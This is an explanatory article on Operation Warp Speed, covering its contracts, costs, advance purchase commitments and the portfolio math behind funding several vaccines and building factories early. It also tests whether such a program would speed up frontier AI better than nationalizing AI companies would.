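# Operation Warp Speed as a model for speeding up frontier AI without state ownership

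## What Operation Warp Speed was and why it is compared with nationalizing AI

Operation Warp Speed (OWS) was a United States government program to speed up the development, manufacture and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020, and vaccination began on 14 December, faster than for any earlier vaccine. Federal agencies paid private companies to develop vaccines, ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and helped the companies find factories, materials and staff. The companies stayed private. People who want the government to speed up other technologies often cite the program as a model. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed it for artificial intelligence in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), as an alternative to a state-run project like the one that built the atomic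 bomb.

### The program and its leaders

According to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*, two federal officials wrote the proposal for the program in April 2020: Robert Kadlec, who ran emergency preparedness at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Peter Marks, who headed the vaccine center at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Marks, a Star Trek fan, came up with the name. Alex Azar, the health secretary, took the proposal to the White House and brought in the Department of Defense as HHS's partner.

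HHS awarded some of the money before the program existed. Its *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* starts the list of actions with $456 million for Johnson & Johnson on 30 March and up to $483 million for Moderna on 16 April. Anyone who credits the program with speeding up Moderna's vaccine has to decide whether to count the April award.

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), led the science as chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, who directed the Army's supply command, led operations. They reported to a board that included the secretaries of both departments, but they could make most decisions without asking permission, according to D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, an economic analysis of the program's design. Kadlec told those researchers that the planners modeled the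 program on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. President Trump made the same comparison at the launch, saying "That means big and that means fast," according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Introduces 'Warp Speed' Leaders to Hasten Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020).

The goal was 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. From more than 100 vaccines in development around the world, officials picked 14, planned to narrow them to about seven, and ended with contracts for six. They wanted candidates that could start large trials between July and November 2020, and companies that could reliably make more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021.

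The six candidates used three technologies, all of which train the immune system to recognize the spike protein on the surface of the virus. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines use tiny fat particles to deliver genetic instructions that the body's cells follow to make the protein. Viral-vector vaccines deliver such instructions inside a harmless, altered cold virus. Protein vaccines contain the purified protein, usually with an added substance that strengthens the immune response. Only the protein method had a record in licensed vaccines, so the other two were riskier.

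The table shows the position on 1 March 2021, based on the contract list in the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress.

| Companies | Technology | Federal contracts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $5.97 billion | Authorized for emergency use |
| Moderna | mRNA | $5.89 billion | Authorized for emergency use |
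| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | Authorized for emergency use |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | In large trials |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | In large trials |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.07 billion | In early trials |

### Trials, authorization and the first injections

A new vaccine normally goes through three phases of clinical trials in people. In phase 1, researchers give it to healthy volunteers, usually fewer than 100, to check its safety and see how side effects change with the dose. In phase 2, they give it to a few dozen to a few hundred volunteers to look for signs that it works and for common short-term side effects. Phase 3 tests safety and effectiveness in a larger group, from several hundred people to many thousands. Johnson & Johnson planned to enroll up to 60,000 in its phase 3 trial.

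Companies usually finish one phase of clinical trials before paying for the next, because later phases cost the most and each phase shows whether the next is worthwhile. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that the OWS companies kept the phases but combined some of them or ran them at the same time. All of the companies still gathered early safety data from a small group before starting large-scale trials.

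The process normally ends with a license from the FDA. In a declared emergency, the FDA can instead grant an emergency use authorization, which temporarily permits the use of an unlicensed product. The legal standard is lower than for a license. The evidence must show that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA also asked for phase 3 results with clear and compelling evidence of safety and effectiveness.

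Pfizer and Moderna both began phase 3 on 27 July 2020. Pfizer's vaccine received authorization on 11 December and Moderna's later that month. Each had shown about 95 percent efficacy in its trial, with about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose. Vaccinations began on 14 December, some weeks before the January deadline.

Supply lagged, and GAO reported that the companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to provide by the end of March. The FDA eventually authorized four of the six candidates. The program was short-lived, with Slaoui leaving in February 2021 and the Biden administration renaming what remained.

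### Why the published costs differ

Published figures for Operation Warp Speed's cost range from $10 billion to about $30 billion, mostly because they date from different times and include different spending.

The administration put the partnership at $10 billion when it launched, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration announces initiative to speed development, distribution of COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). By 31 December 2020 the two departments had legally committed about $13 billion, by GAO's count. The usual official figure is $18 billion, for which D’Souza and colleagues cite the contract list of March 2021. That list has no total, but the contracts for the six candidates add up to about $18.2 billion. Needles, syringes and vials cost nearly $1 billion more.

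Kadlec and another official, Paul Mango, who wrote a book about the program, suggested a higher cost of $26–30 billion. Later government counts are in or near that range. HHS had obligated $25.1 billion for vaccine work by the end of May 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021). HHS's emergency-medicines agency and the Department of Defense had committed about $29 billion by January 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2022). These totals include some work outside OWS and orders that the government placed in 2021. Moderna's order alone grew from 200 million doses in December 2020 to 300 million by March 2021.

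The $13 billion figure is probably the most useful for judging speed, because orders placed in 2021 cannot have brought forward an injection given in December 2020. Even the higher figures are modest compared with spending on other crash programs. In 2023 dollars, D'Souza and colleagues put OWS at $21 billion, the Manhattan Project at $37 billion and the Apollo moon program at $177 billion.

### From vaccines to frontier AI

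Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. In the United States these companies are private. Laye describes a small group of commercial labs in Silicon Valley, with affiliated teams in London and Paris, and says nearly all the leading teams grew out of two companies, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Nationalization is when the state takes ownership of a private company or its assets. By late 2026, American politicians and commentators were proposing it for AI in several forms. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described as a tax to fill a public investment fund. The bill would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest American AI companies, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying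 you thousands* (2026), and an independent commission could block company decisions that hurt the public. Republicans have also given the federal government stakes in private companies, and in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick mocked them for doing so after years of calling Democrats socialists. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) demanded outright nationalization, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

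Few of these people want the state to own AI companies so that AI will arrive sooner. Sanders wants to share the profits, and Ackerman wants to take power away from the owners. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who opposes the idea, gives the usual reasons for central control of a technology, which are safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth, and speed is not among them. Beall's *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) comes closer to citing speed, since it includes nationalization "if necessary" among the drastic measures that the United States may need within as little as three years.

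Laye asks how much the American government should do in the AI race with China, whose government directs AI research closely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. Laye reports that they doubted the American government could manage AI development directly. The talent is too specialized and scattered, and private companies already lead. Laye concludes that a second Warp Speed is feasible but a second Manhattan Project is not. The government would define a target (AIR-10, an AI system that compresses ten years of AI research progress into one), fund some ambitious research in public labs and start-ups, coordinate computing power and infrastructure, and protect the labs from spies. Laye was "certain" that with these measures AIR-10 would arrive within a year.

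Laye is confident in the proposal but doesn't forecast when AIR-10 would arrive without the program, so nobody can work out how much time it would save. Laye borrows mainly the coordination and the name from Operation Warp Speed. The proposal's list leaves out advance orders and payment for factories before approval, which took most of the money in 2020.

The two precedents also overlap, because Kadlec and the other planners of OWS modeled it on the Manhattan Project. Like that project, OWS pursued several approaches at once, built factories early and put two powerful leaders in charge, but it left the vaccine companies in private hands. The comparison with AI depends on whether private ownership helped.

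### The argument under test

Laid out in full, the case for a Warp Speed over nationalization has four premises:

1. OWS brought vaccines forward materially.
2. It did so by means that need no state ownership.
3. Those means would relieve what limits frontier AI.
4. State ownership of the developers would cost more speed than it would add.

Conclusion: a program on the Warp Speed model would speed up frontier AI more than nationalizing its developers would.

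The argument is only about speed and does not address whether more speed is desirable. Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast could accept the whole argument and see it as a reason to avoid such a program.

The vaccines came quickly, but it is unclear how much of the speed the program caused. Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first to win authorization, took no federal money for development and joined the program only as a seller of doses. Vaccine makers could also build on a decade of publicly funded research on coronaviruses and mRNA. D’Souza and colleagues write that OWS cut a typical ten-year timeline to ten months, but the time saved should be measured against how long Pfizer, Moderna and the others would have taken in 2020 without the program. That is much harder to establish.

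The government did not need to own the companies in Operation Warp Speed, but it owned the doses it paid for, and HHS planned for federal scientists to oversee trial protocols that companies would normally have written themselves. American Affairs calls it absurd to credit the market for the result, since the government organized and led the whole effort. Defenders of the AI version therefore have to show that the government can control AI companies as closely as OWS's success required, without buying them.

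The weakest premise in the comparison may be that a lack of money or demand holds back frontier AI. D'Souza and colleagues, who admire OWS, argue that such a program solves no problem when a product already has a ready commercial market. Their candidates for a new program include carbon removal, which almost nobody will pay for unprompted. AI companies have paying customers and eager investors. If money and demand don't limit them, orders and subsidies would save little time, leaving only whatever coordination could add.

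If state ownership slows the AI companies down and the Warp Speed tools do nothing, the tools are still better for speed than nationalization, but so is leaving the companies alone. The conclusion that the tools are better than nationalization also doesn't require ownership to slow the companies down, because ownership could add some speed on balance and still add less than the tools would. A government could also combine the two policies. If it owned the AI companies, it could still order in advance, build early and clear regulatory delays, so ownership has to be judged on what it would add to those tools or take away from them.

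## Advance purchase commitments and how they paid vaccine makers

Operation Warp Speed spent most of its money through contracts with the six vaccine makers, and those contracts combined push and pull funding. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for development even if it fails, while pull funding pays only for success. Christopher Snyder, an economist who has helped design such payments, pointed out in Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market* that the most familiar pull incentive is the ordinary market, where a company that builds a much better car battery can expect plenty of buyers. Governments and charities add pull funding when the market's reward is too small.

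### Prizes, market commitments and purchase agreements

The simplest pull incentive is a prize, a fixed sum for solving a stated problem. Britain's Board of Longitude awarded prizes after 1714 to people who could work out a ship's longitude to within one degree. A prize pays once, so it gives the winner no reason to make the product in large quantities.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidize a future product from any supplier whose product meets a stated specification, so the reward depends on sales. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, whose victims mostly live in countries too poor to reward a vaccine maker.

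An advance purchase agreement is narrower. The buyer contracts with a named firm for a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist or that regulators have not yet approved. If the product fails, the firm usually hasn't breached the contract.

Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), a guide by one of the founders of a carbon-removal fund, gives a rough way of choosing between a prize or patent, a direct contract, and an advance market commitment (AMC). A prize or patent is enough if the product will sell without help once it is invented. A direct contract is less work if the buyer already knows who will make the product. An AMC suits a buyer who can describe the product but can't pick the maker, and who expects demand to stay weak after the invention.

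Operation Warp Speed wasn't really an AMC, though the same guide calls it the second vaccine AMC and many others have used the label. Each contract named one company, so a seventh company with a better vaccine would have had no claim on the money. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that there were no explicit AMCs for COVID-19. They suggest two reasons. Government lawyers and purchasing offices weren't familiar with AMCs, and learning about them in an emergency takes time. A successful supplier could also have left the AMC for any country that offered slightly more per dose.

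### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The standard example of an advance market commitment (AMC) was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and sepsis. The World Health Organization estimated that it was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. The existing vaccine covered the strains common in rich countries. In 2007 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia pledged $1.45 billion for a vaccine suited to developing countries, and the Gates Foundation added $50 million. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, opened the program in 2009.

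*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the terms of the commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. Each company that joined agreed to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it got a share of the $1.5 billion fund in proportion to its promised capacity. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million could draw 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. Gavi paid this as a top-up on early doses. According to Works in Progress, companies received up to $7 a dose for the first 20 percent of doses and only $3.50, which economists call the tail price, for the rest. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) presents the central bargain as donors paying a premium at the start and companies continuing to supply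 doses at lower prices for years.

The design is meant to solve what economists call a hold-up problem, which *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models formally. A vaccine company pays for research and factories before it negotiates a price. Once it has spent that money, a powerful buyer can bargain the price down towards the cost of making one more dose, and the company will still sell. A company that expects this builds too little, or never starts. If the buyer commits to a price first, the company can safely invest. Linking the fund to capacity also keeps a sole supplier from building a small factory and collecting the whole fund slowly, as it could with a flat subsidy per dose.

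In 2010, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine a year. By 2016, Gavi was distributing more than 160 million doses a year in 60 of the 73 eligible countries. By 2018, nearly half of the children in those countries had received the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and his colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

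It is less clear how much of this the AMC caused. It probably did little for invention, because vaccines against the right strains were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Snyder told Statecraft that the companies would likely have finished them anyway, because the earlier version sold for $180 a course in rich countries. Works in Progress credits the AMC with speeding up both development and distribution by five years, but the underlying estimate covers only distribution.

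The estimate comes from a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues admit that they have no valid counterfactual, and all three of them sat on the expert group that helped design the program. Snyder adds that Gavi spent $3.3 billion of its own money alongside the fund, and spending nearly $5 billion on a vaccine should produce results under any contract.

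Activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price had to be high enough to persuade a company to take part, which included covering factories and the risk that richer countries would demand the same discount. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk of refusal, though that figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings. They concede that at least one company would probably have joined for less, since both stayed in when the price fell to $2.90.

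The best-documented advance market commitment (AMC) seems to have sped up the manufacture and delivery of a product that was nearly ready. Vaccine makers had similar work ahead of them in the second half of 2020. There is much less evidence that an AMC can bring forward an invention. The Center for Global Development counted only a handful of AMCs by August 2026, which it explains by saying that they are expensive and slow to design, and that few institutions can run them.

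### The break-even rule

Pull funding has to be generous because most attempts fail. Suppose a company must spend C to develop a product, has a probability p of succeeding, and receives a reward R only if it succeeds. Its expected revenue is p × R. If it cares only about averages, it takes part when p × R is at least C, which means:

R ≥ C / p

A company with a one-in-four chance of success needs a reward of four times its costs to break even on average. The reward has to be higher to also cover the cost of producing the doses and any extra return for bearing risk.

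D'Souza and colleagues use the rule to compare push with pull. They imagine two vaccine candidates that each cost $1 billion to bring through trials and into production. One has a 50 percent chance of success and needs a reward of $2 billion, while the other has a 10 percent chance and needs $10 billion. If a government wants both and has to make everyone the same offer, it must promise $10 billion to any company that succeeds. It would expect to spend $10 billion × (50% + 10%), or $6 billion. Under push, it would pay the costs of both candidates directly, for $2 billion.

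The extra $4 billion all goes to the stronger company, which expects $5 billion in revenue for a $1 billion investment. If the government knew each company's chances, it could offer the stronger one $2 billion and the weaker one $10 billion. It would then expect to spend $1 billion on each, the same as under push. Pull costs more here only because the government has to offer every company enough to attract the one least likely to succeed.

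This makes long shots very expensive. With a $2 billion reward, the government attracts only the stronger company and expects to pay $1 billion. Raising the reward to $10 billion attracts a second company but adds $5 billion to the expected bill. If the two companies' candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting at least one vaccine rises from 50 to 55 percent. With push funding, the government could get the same five-point increase for $1 billion.

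Pull has one advantage in the example. If both candidates fail, which would happen 45 percent of the time, the government pays nothing, while under push it loses $2 billion. There is also a 5 percent chance that both succeed and the government owes $20 billion.

### Why the economists advised 85 percent push

In mid-2020, Ahuja and colleagues, including Kremer, Glennerster and Snyder, advised governments to cover about 85 percent of companies' costs directly, through push funding, and leave the remaining 15 percent to pull funding. They call the number a heuristic and didn't derive it from a model. They reasoned that push and pull funding fail in different ways.

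A government that only pays development costs up front has trouble telling serious candidates from hopeless ones, and the hopeless ones have good reason to apply. Economists call this adverse selection. The companies it chooses can pad their costs, for instance by charging overhead from other products to the vaccine program. They also lose little if they finish late or never finish. Requiring companies to pay 15 percent of the costs deters applicants who don't believe in their own product and gives the others a reason to control their spending.

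Besides its price, the main fault of pull funding is that it is poorly suited to speeding up delivery. If a contract sets no delivery dates, a company can save money by building a small factory and filling the order over several years. The government can add penalties for lateness, but a month's delay in a pandemic does so much harm that no company would accept a penalty to match. The delay may not be the company's fault, since a trial can stall if too few volunteers catch the virus. A small company such as Moderna might also have been unable to raise enough capital on the promise of a reward it could easily miss.

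Factories are easier to pay for directly, because a company controls when it builds one and an auditor can check roughly what it cost. The government can therefore ask for a factory and pay for it without waiting for the trial results. Push funding is a worse fit for research towards a distant invention, since the government can't tell how much work the problem needs or who should do it. Kremer and Glennerster designed the AMC for this kind of research.

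To cover the 15 percent of factory costs that push funding left to companies, Ahuja and colleagues proposed a bonus on the first courses that any company delivered within a fixed period after approval. (A course is the full set of doses for one person.) For a worldwide portfolio of 18 candidates, installing the factories would cost about $280 billion, of which push funding would cover $238 billion. Companies would pay the remaining $1.50 for each course of yearly capacity, and would earn the bonus only on their first three months of output, a quarter of that capacity. The weakest candidate had a 13.2 percent chance of success, so to break even it would need $1.50 divided by a quarter and then by 13.2 percent, or about $45 a course. Adding $1 for making the course and then a 50 percent margin for risk brings the price to about $69.

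At that price the government would expect to pay $112 billion in bonuses to attract $42 billion of private investment, and the whole program would cost $350 billion. A version with less push funding would cost $418 billion. Ahuja and colleagues describe it as 60 percent push, although their figure of $196 billion for push funding is 70 percent of the companies' costs. The government pays more when the companies carry more of the risk, but the companies then have a stronger incentive to finish on time.

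### What the six contracts paid

Published accounts disagree about whether the vaccine makers would have lost money if their vaccines had failed. The Belfer Center's *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* claims that the government paid companies only if their vaccines passed clinical trials. D'Souza and colleagues acknowledge that every company except Pfizer took some push funding, which pays for development whether or not the vaccine succeeds, but they describe all six purchase contracts as promising payment per dose once a vaccine was authorized.

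GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), based on a review of the awards, reports that only Pfizer had to wait for authorization to be paid. The Department of Defense paid the other five companies for meeting milestones along the way.

The table shows each company's first production order, all for 100 million doses. GAO states a price per dose for Pfizer and Moderna. For the others, the price per dose is the award divided by the number of doses. The Johnson & Johnson development award comes from HHS's list, and the rest of the table comes from GAO.

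| Company | First order | Per dose | Separate development money | If the vaccine failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | $19.50 | None | No payment |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | $12.25, plus $3 for authorization by 31 January 2021 | $430 million in April 2020 | Payment for milestones met; the government could end the contract |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1 billion, August 2020 | $10 | $456 million in March 2020 | Payment for milestones met; full price for finished doses and part of the price for unfinished ones |
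| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | $12 | Yes | Payment for milestones met; a share for work done, plus reasonable costs of stopping |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | $16 | Yes | Payment for milestones met; negotiated reimbursement for work done |
| Sanofi/GSK | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | $18 | Yes | Payment for milestones met; negotiated reimbursement for work done |

These first orders total $8.75 billion, of which $6.8 billion was in contracts that paid even if the vaccine was not authorized. The development awards were also push funding. Ahuja and colleagues, who had not seen the full contracts, similarly described the 2020 deals as primarily push funding.

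Milestone payments are a little stricter than grants, because the company has to reach each stage to be paid. The termination clauses also limited what the government could lose. Defense officials told GAO that they used these clauses to adjust how much they relied on each company as they learned about its vaccine. Officials said the interim payments helped Moderna with cash flow.

By November 2020 the government had awarded the six companies an estimated $12.8 billion, of which Pfizer's $1.95 billion was 15 percent. Ahuja and colleagues also wanted to leave 15 percent to pull funding, but they wanted every company to have that share of its own costs at stake. In practice, Pfizer carried all of its risk and the other five carried much less.

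Moderna's bonus came closest to what Ahuja and colleagues had in mind. It added $3 a dose, or $300 million on the first order, and Moderna earned it when the FDA authorized its vaccine on 18 December, six weeks before the deadline. But the bonus depended on the date of authorization, while Ahuja and colleagues had wanted to reward early delivery. Moderna and Pfizer then fell behind on their deliveries.

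Repeat orders were probably a bigger attraction than the bonus. Moderna's contract gave the government four options, each to buy another 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose. By February 2021 the government had used two, worth $3.3 billion, more than twice the value of the first order. It had not promised to buy these doses, but a company with a working vaccine in a pandemic could reasonably expect the orders.

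For the same reason, the purchase contracts may have motivated companies less than their size suggests. Ahuja and colleagues think the agreed prices were fairly close to average cost, and that companies should have expected to sell a safe and effective vaccine at similar or higher prices without any agreement. The contracts mostly gave companies security. In earlier outbreaks, governments had promised money and then lost interest when the virus faded, leaving companies to bear the cost of their investments. A signed order also helped companies borrow and get suppliers to cooperate.

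### Why Pfizer refused development money

Pfizer's terms were the simplest of the six. The government would pay $19.50 a dose, after authorization and as the doses arrived. If Pfizer abandoned the vaccine because of poor safety or efficacy results, the government could end the agreement within 30 days and neither side would owe the other anything.

Pfizer gained independence by refusing development money. The other five companies agreed to let federal officials into their manufacturing plants to watch production and spot problems, but Pfizer didn't have to. Their contracts also let the government have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the company chose to stop producing or selling it. Defense officials told GAO that they couldn't get this clause from Pfizer because the government had played no part in developing its vaccine. Pfizer also pointed out that its agreement gave the government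 no "march-in" rights, the legal power to make a company license an invention that public money helped create.

Few of the other companies could have made the same choice. Pfizer was large enough to use its own money to run trials and build capacity before approval, and it manufactured its own doses for the American market. D'Souza and colleagues doubt that a company of Moderna's size could have raised what it needed in time. Pfizer's higher price may also have been part of the trade. It got $7.25 more per dose than Moderna's basic rate, though the government had paid separately for much of Moderna's development.

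The order alone would not have justified much risk. In the model that D'Souza and colleagues use, the leading mRNA candidates each had a 21.6 percent chance of success. By the break-even rule, a $1.95 billion order at those odds justifies investing about $420 million, even if the doses cost nothing to make. If Pfizer was risking more than that, it was counting on better odds or on selling many more doses than the government had ordered. The agreement came in July 2020, the month Pfizer began its phase 3 trial, so the order could have sped up earlier stages of development only if Pfizer anticipated it.

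## Betting on several vaccines and building factories before approval

Vaccine makers normally finish one step before paying for the next. They rarely pay for large-scale manufacturing until they know the vaccine works, so they usually build most of their factory capacity after the trials and the license. Some manufacturing has to come before the license, because the FDA reviews the production process first.

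In 2020 the companies in Operation Warp Speed overlapped almost every step of vaccine development. At least half of them began phase 1 before finishing certain animal studies, according to GAO, and some relied on studies of earlier vaccines made with the same technology. One company told GAO that it reviewed phase 2 data for three weeks before starting phase 3, instead of the usual six months. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1. One company also skipped the search for the smallest effective dose and chose one likely to work, accepting that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

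Overlapping the trials mostly removed waiting time, but building manufacturing capacity and making vaccines before knowing whether they worked or would be approved put much more money at stake. Economists call this at-risk manufacturing. Five of the six companies had started large-scale production by January 2021.

AI companies already build data centers ahead of the models that will use them, but vaccine makers had little reason to build early. A fixed price per dose pays the same for slow delivery as for fast, and a company whose vaccine will probably fail will want to see the trial results before building a factory. A government that wants factories early therefore has to carry much of the risk and decide how many vaccines to back.

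### Why four good candidates are not four separate chances

Backing several vaccines helps less than it seems to if they are likely to fail for the same reason. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, measured this effect with a model that Ahuja and colleagues had built from published studies and conversations with experts. In the model, a candidate has to clear four hurdles:

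- There is a 10 percent chance that no vaccine works against COVID-19.
- Each platform, meaning the basic technology, has a 20 percent chance of failing. The figure is 40 percent for mRNA, because no licensed vaccine had used it.
- Each subcategory of a platform has a 20 percent chance of failing.
- The individual candidate can fail too. The chance is 50 percent for one already in phase 3 and higher for those at earlier stages.

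Inactivated vaccines, one of the older platforms, contain killed virus. One in phase 3 had a 28.8 percent chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), compared with 21.6 percent (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5) for the best mRNA candidates.

D’Souza and colleagues use these figures to choose four vaccines. The four with the best individual odds each had a 28.8 percent chance. Three were inactivated vaccines and one used a viral vector. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

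1 – (1 – 0.288)⁴ = 74.3 percent

The true figure in the model is 63.1 percent. If a COVID-19 vaccine is possible at all, the chance that the inactivated platform and its subcategory both work is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. If they do, at least one of the three candidates succeeds 87.5 percent of the time, so the group has a 56 percent chance of success. The viral-vector candidate has a 32 percent chance. The chance that both groups fail is 0.44 × 0.68, or about 30 percent, which leaves about a 70 percent chance of at least one success. Multiplying by the 90 percent chance that a vaccine is possible gives 63.1 percent.

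Most of the lost 11 points comes from the shared platform. Four equally promising candidates on four different platforms would have had about a 71 percent chance of at least one success, even though they would still share the risk that no vaccine works. A government that backed only inactivated vaccines could not exceed 57.6 percent, however many it bought, because that is the chance that the platform works at all.

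Replacing one of the three inactivated vaccines with the best mRNA candidate raises the chance of at least one success from 63.1 to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA candidate is more likely to fail, because its failure is less correlated with the failure of the others.

OWS backed two candidates on each of three platforms and no inactivated vaccines. GAO notes that none of the three platforms required growing the virus, which saved time and avoided a safety problem. If all six candidates had been in phase 3, the program would have had about a 74 percent chance of at least one success under the model's inputs, the same as with four independent candidates. There would still have been about a one-in-four chance of spending the money and getting nothing.

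Left to themselves, companies may not spread out like this. D'Souza and colleagues use a theoretical model by the economists Hopenhayn and Squintani, in which researchers crowd into the most promising areas because each one ignores the rewards it takes from the others. A company that expects the same revenue from any vaccine technology will prefer an inactivated vaccine with a 28.8 percent chance of success to an mRNA vaccine with a 21.6 percent chance. But once the portfolio holds two inactivated vaccines and a viral vector, the public gains more from adding the mRNA vaccine, which raises the chance of at least one success by 7.6 percentage points, than from adding a third inactivated vaccine, which raises it by 4.9.

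This is a good reason for officials to reconsider an unpopular technology, but it does less to explain what companies did in 2020. Pfizer put its own money into mRNA. Companies also compete to be first, and developers could adapt mRNA to a new virus quickly, so companies had a reason to choose the riskier platform that the simple version of the theory leaves out.

### When early building pays

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for one more early factory. The factory costs K, and the vaccine it would make has a chance p of succeeding. Adding the candidate raises the chance that the program gets at least one working vaccine by Δp. If building early saves m months, and each month is worth B, the factory is worth building when:

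Δp × m × B > (1 – p) × K

The left side is the expected gain from having a vaccine sooner, and the right side is the expected cost of a factory for a vaccine that fails. With only one candidate, Δp equals p. As the portfolio grows, Δp shrinks because another vaccine will probably succeed anyway.

D'Souza and colleagues report an estimate that having the program's capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States, or $130 billion a month. Athey and colleagues assume that capacity costs $10 for each course a factory can make in a year. Supplying 250 million people within three months takes a capacity of a billion courses a year, so at that price each candidate's factory would cost $10 billion.

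The sixth candidate in the ranking, a protein vaccine in phase 2, had an 18.4 percent chance of success and added 3.7 percentage points to the portfolio's chance of success. Its factory is worth building even though it will probably make nothing useful, because the expected gain of $14.4 billion (0.037 × 3 × $130 billion) exceeds the expected waste of $8.2 billion (0.816 × $10 billion).

The ninth candidate, another inactivated vaccine, has a 28.8 percent chance of success on its own but adds only 1.7 points to the overall chance. Its expected gain of $6.6 billion is less than its expected waste of $7.1 billion, so with these numbers the government should stop at eight.

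The rule is rough because it counts a factory as wasted only if its vaccine fails, when a second or third success may also leave capacity idle. In the other direction, it ignores that a government can sometimes convert a failed vaccine's factory to make a successful one. The three months are also an assumption. D'Souza and colleagues write that the lag between planning a factory and producing vaccine can be months or years, and a longer lag makes early building more valuable.

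The size of a factory matters as well as when it is ready. In an example from Athey and colleagues, vaccinating 70 percent of the world takes 21 months at a given capacity and 10.5 months at double that capacity. Most of the benefit goes to people who would have waited longest. If the queue is a year long, doubling capacity saves two weeks for someone who would have waited a month and six months for the last person in line.

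### One bet after another

Trying the candidates one at a time and stopping at the first success would save a government money but delay the vaccine. Suppose each candidate takes a year to develop and the government tries Athey and colleagues' top four in ranked order. It would pay for 2.6 candidates on average instead of four, which saves about $14 billion at $10 billion each. If one succeeded, the vaccine would take nearly two years on average to arrive. The saving is about a tenth of the value of getting a vaccine one month sooner.

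Developing several candidates at once is harder to justify when the problem is less urgent. Trying one approach at a time also lets researchers learn from each failure before they start again, which matters most when the basic science is unsettled. D'Souza and colleagues use this reasoning to defend the Biden administration's Cancer Moonshot, which had $1.8 billion to spend over seven years. They think cancer research may still need discoveries that build on each other. Parallel development also has a smaller advantage, because several vaccines can share one control group and so need fewer volunteers in total.

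### How much overspending a crisis justifies

D'Souza and colleagues also argue that a government unsure how much to spend in a crisis should err towards spending too much. They add the program's spending to the expected harm if it fails. Each dollar above the best level of spending raises this total by at most a dollar, while each dollar of shortfall can add many dollars of expected harm.

The argument shows which mistake is worse, but not how much to spend. It also assumes that more money buys more capacity. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that if the materials and equipment for factories are scarce enough, governments will compete for factories instead of doses. Federal officials helped companies with supplies, but shortages persisted into 2021.

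The U.S. estimates also suggest that the asymmetry is weaker than it sounds, at least near the recommended budget. Ahuja and colleagues calculated that the best American program would cost $55.5 billion and bring expected benefits of $301.7 billion, a net gain of about $246 billion. Half that budget would have kept 91 percent of the net gain. Underspending by $28 billion would therefore have cost about $22 billion, and overspending by the same amount would have cost at most $28 billion. Losses become severe only when the program is much smaller than half the recommended budget.

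### Six candidates or fifteen

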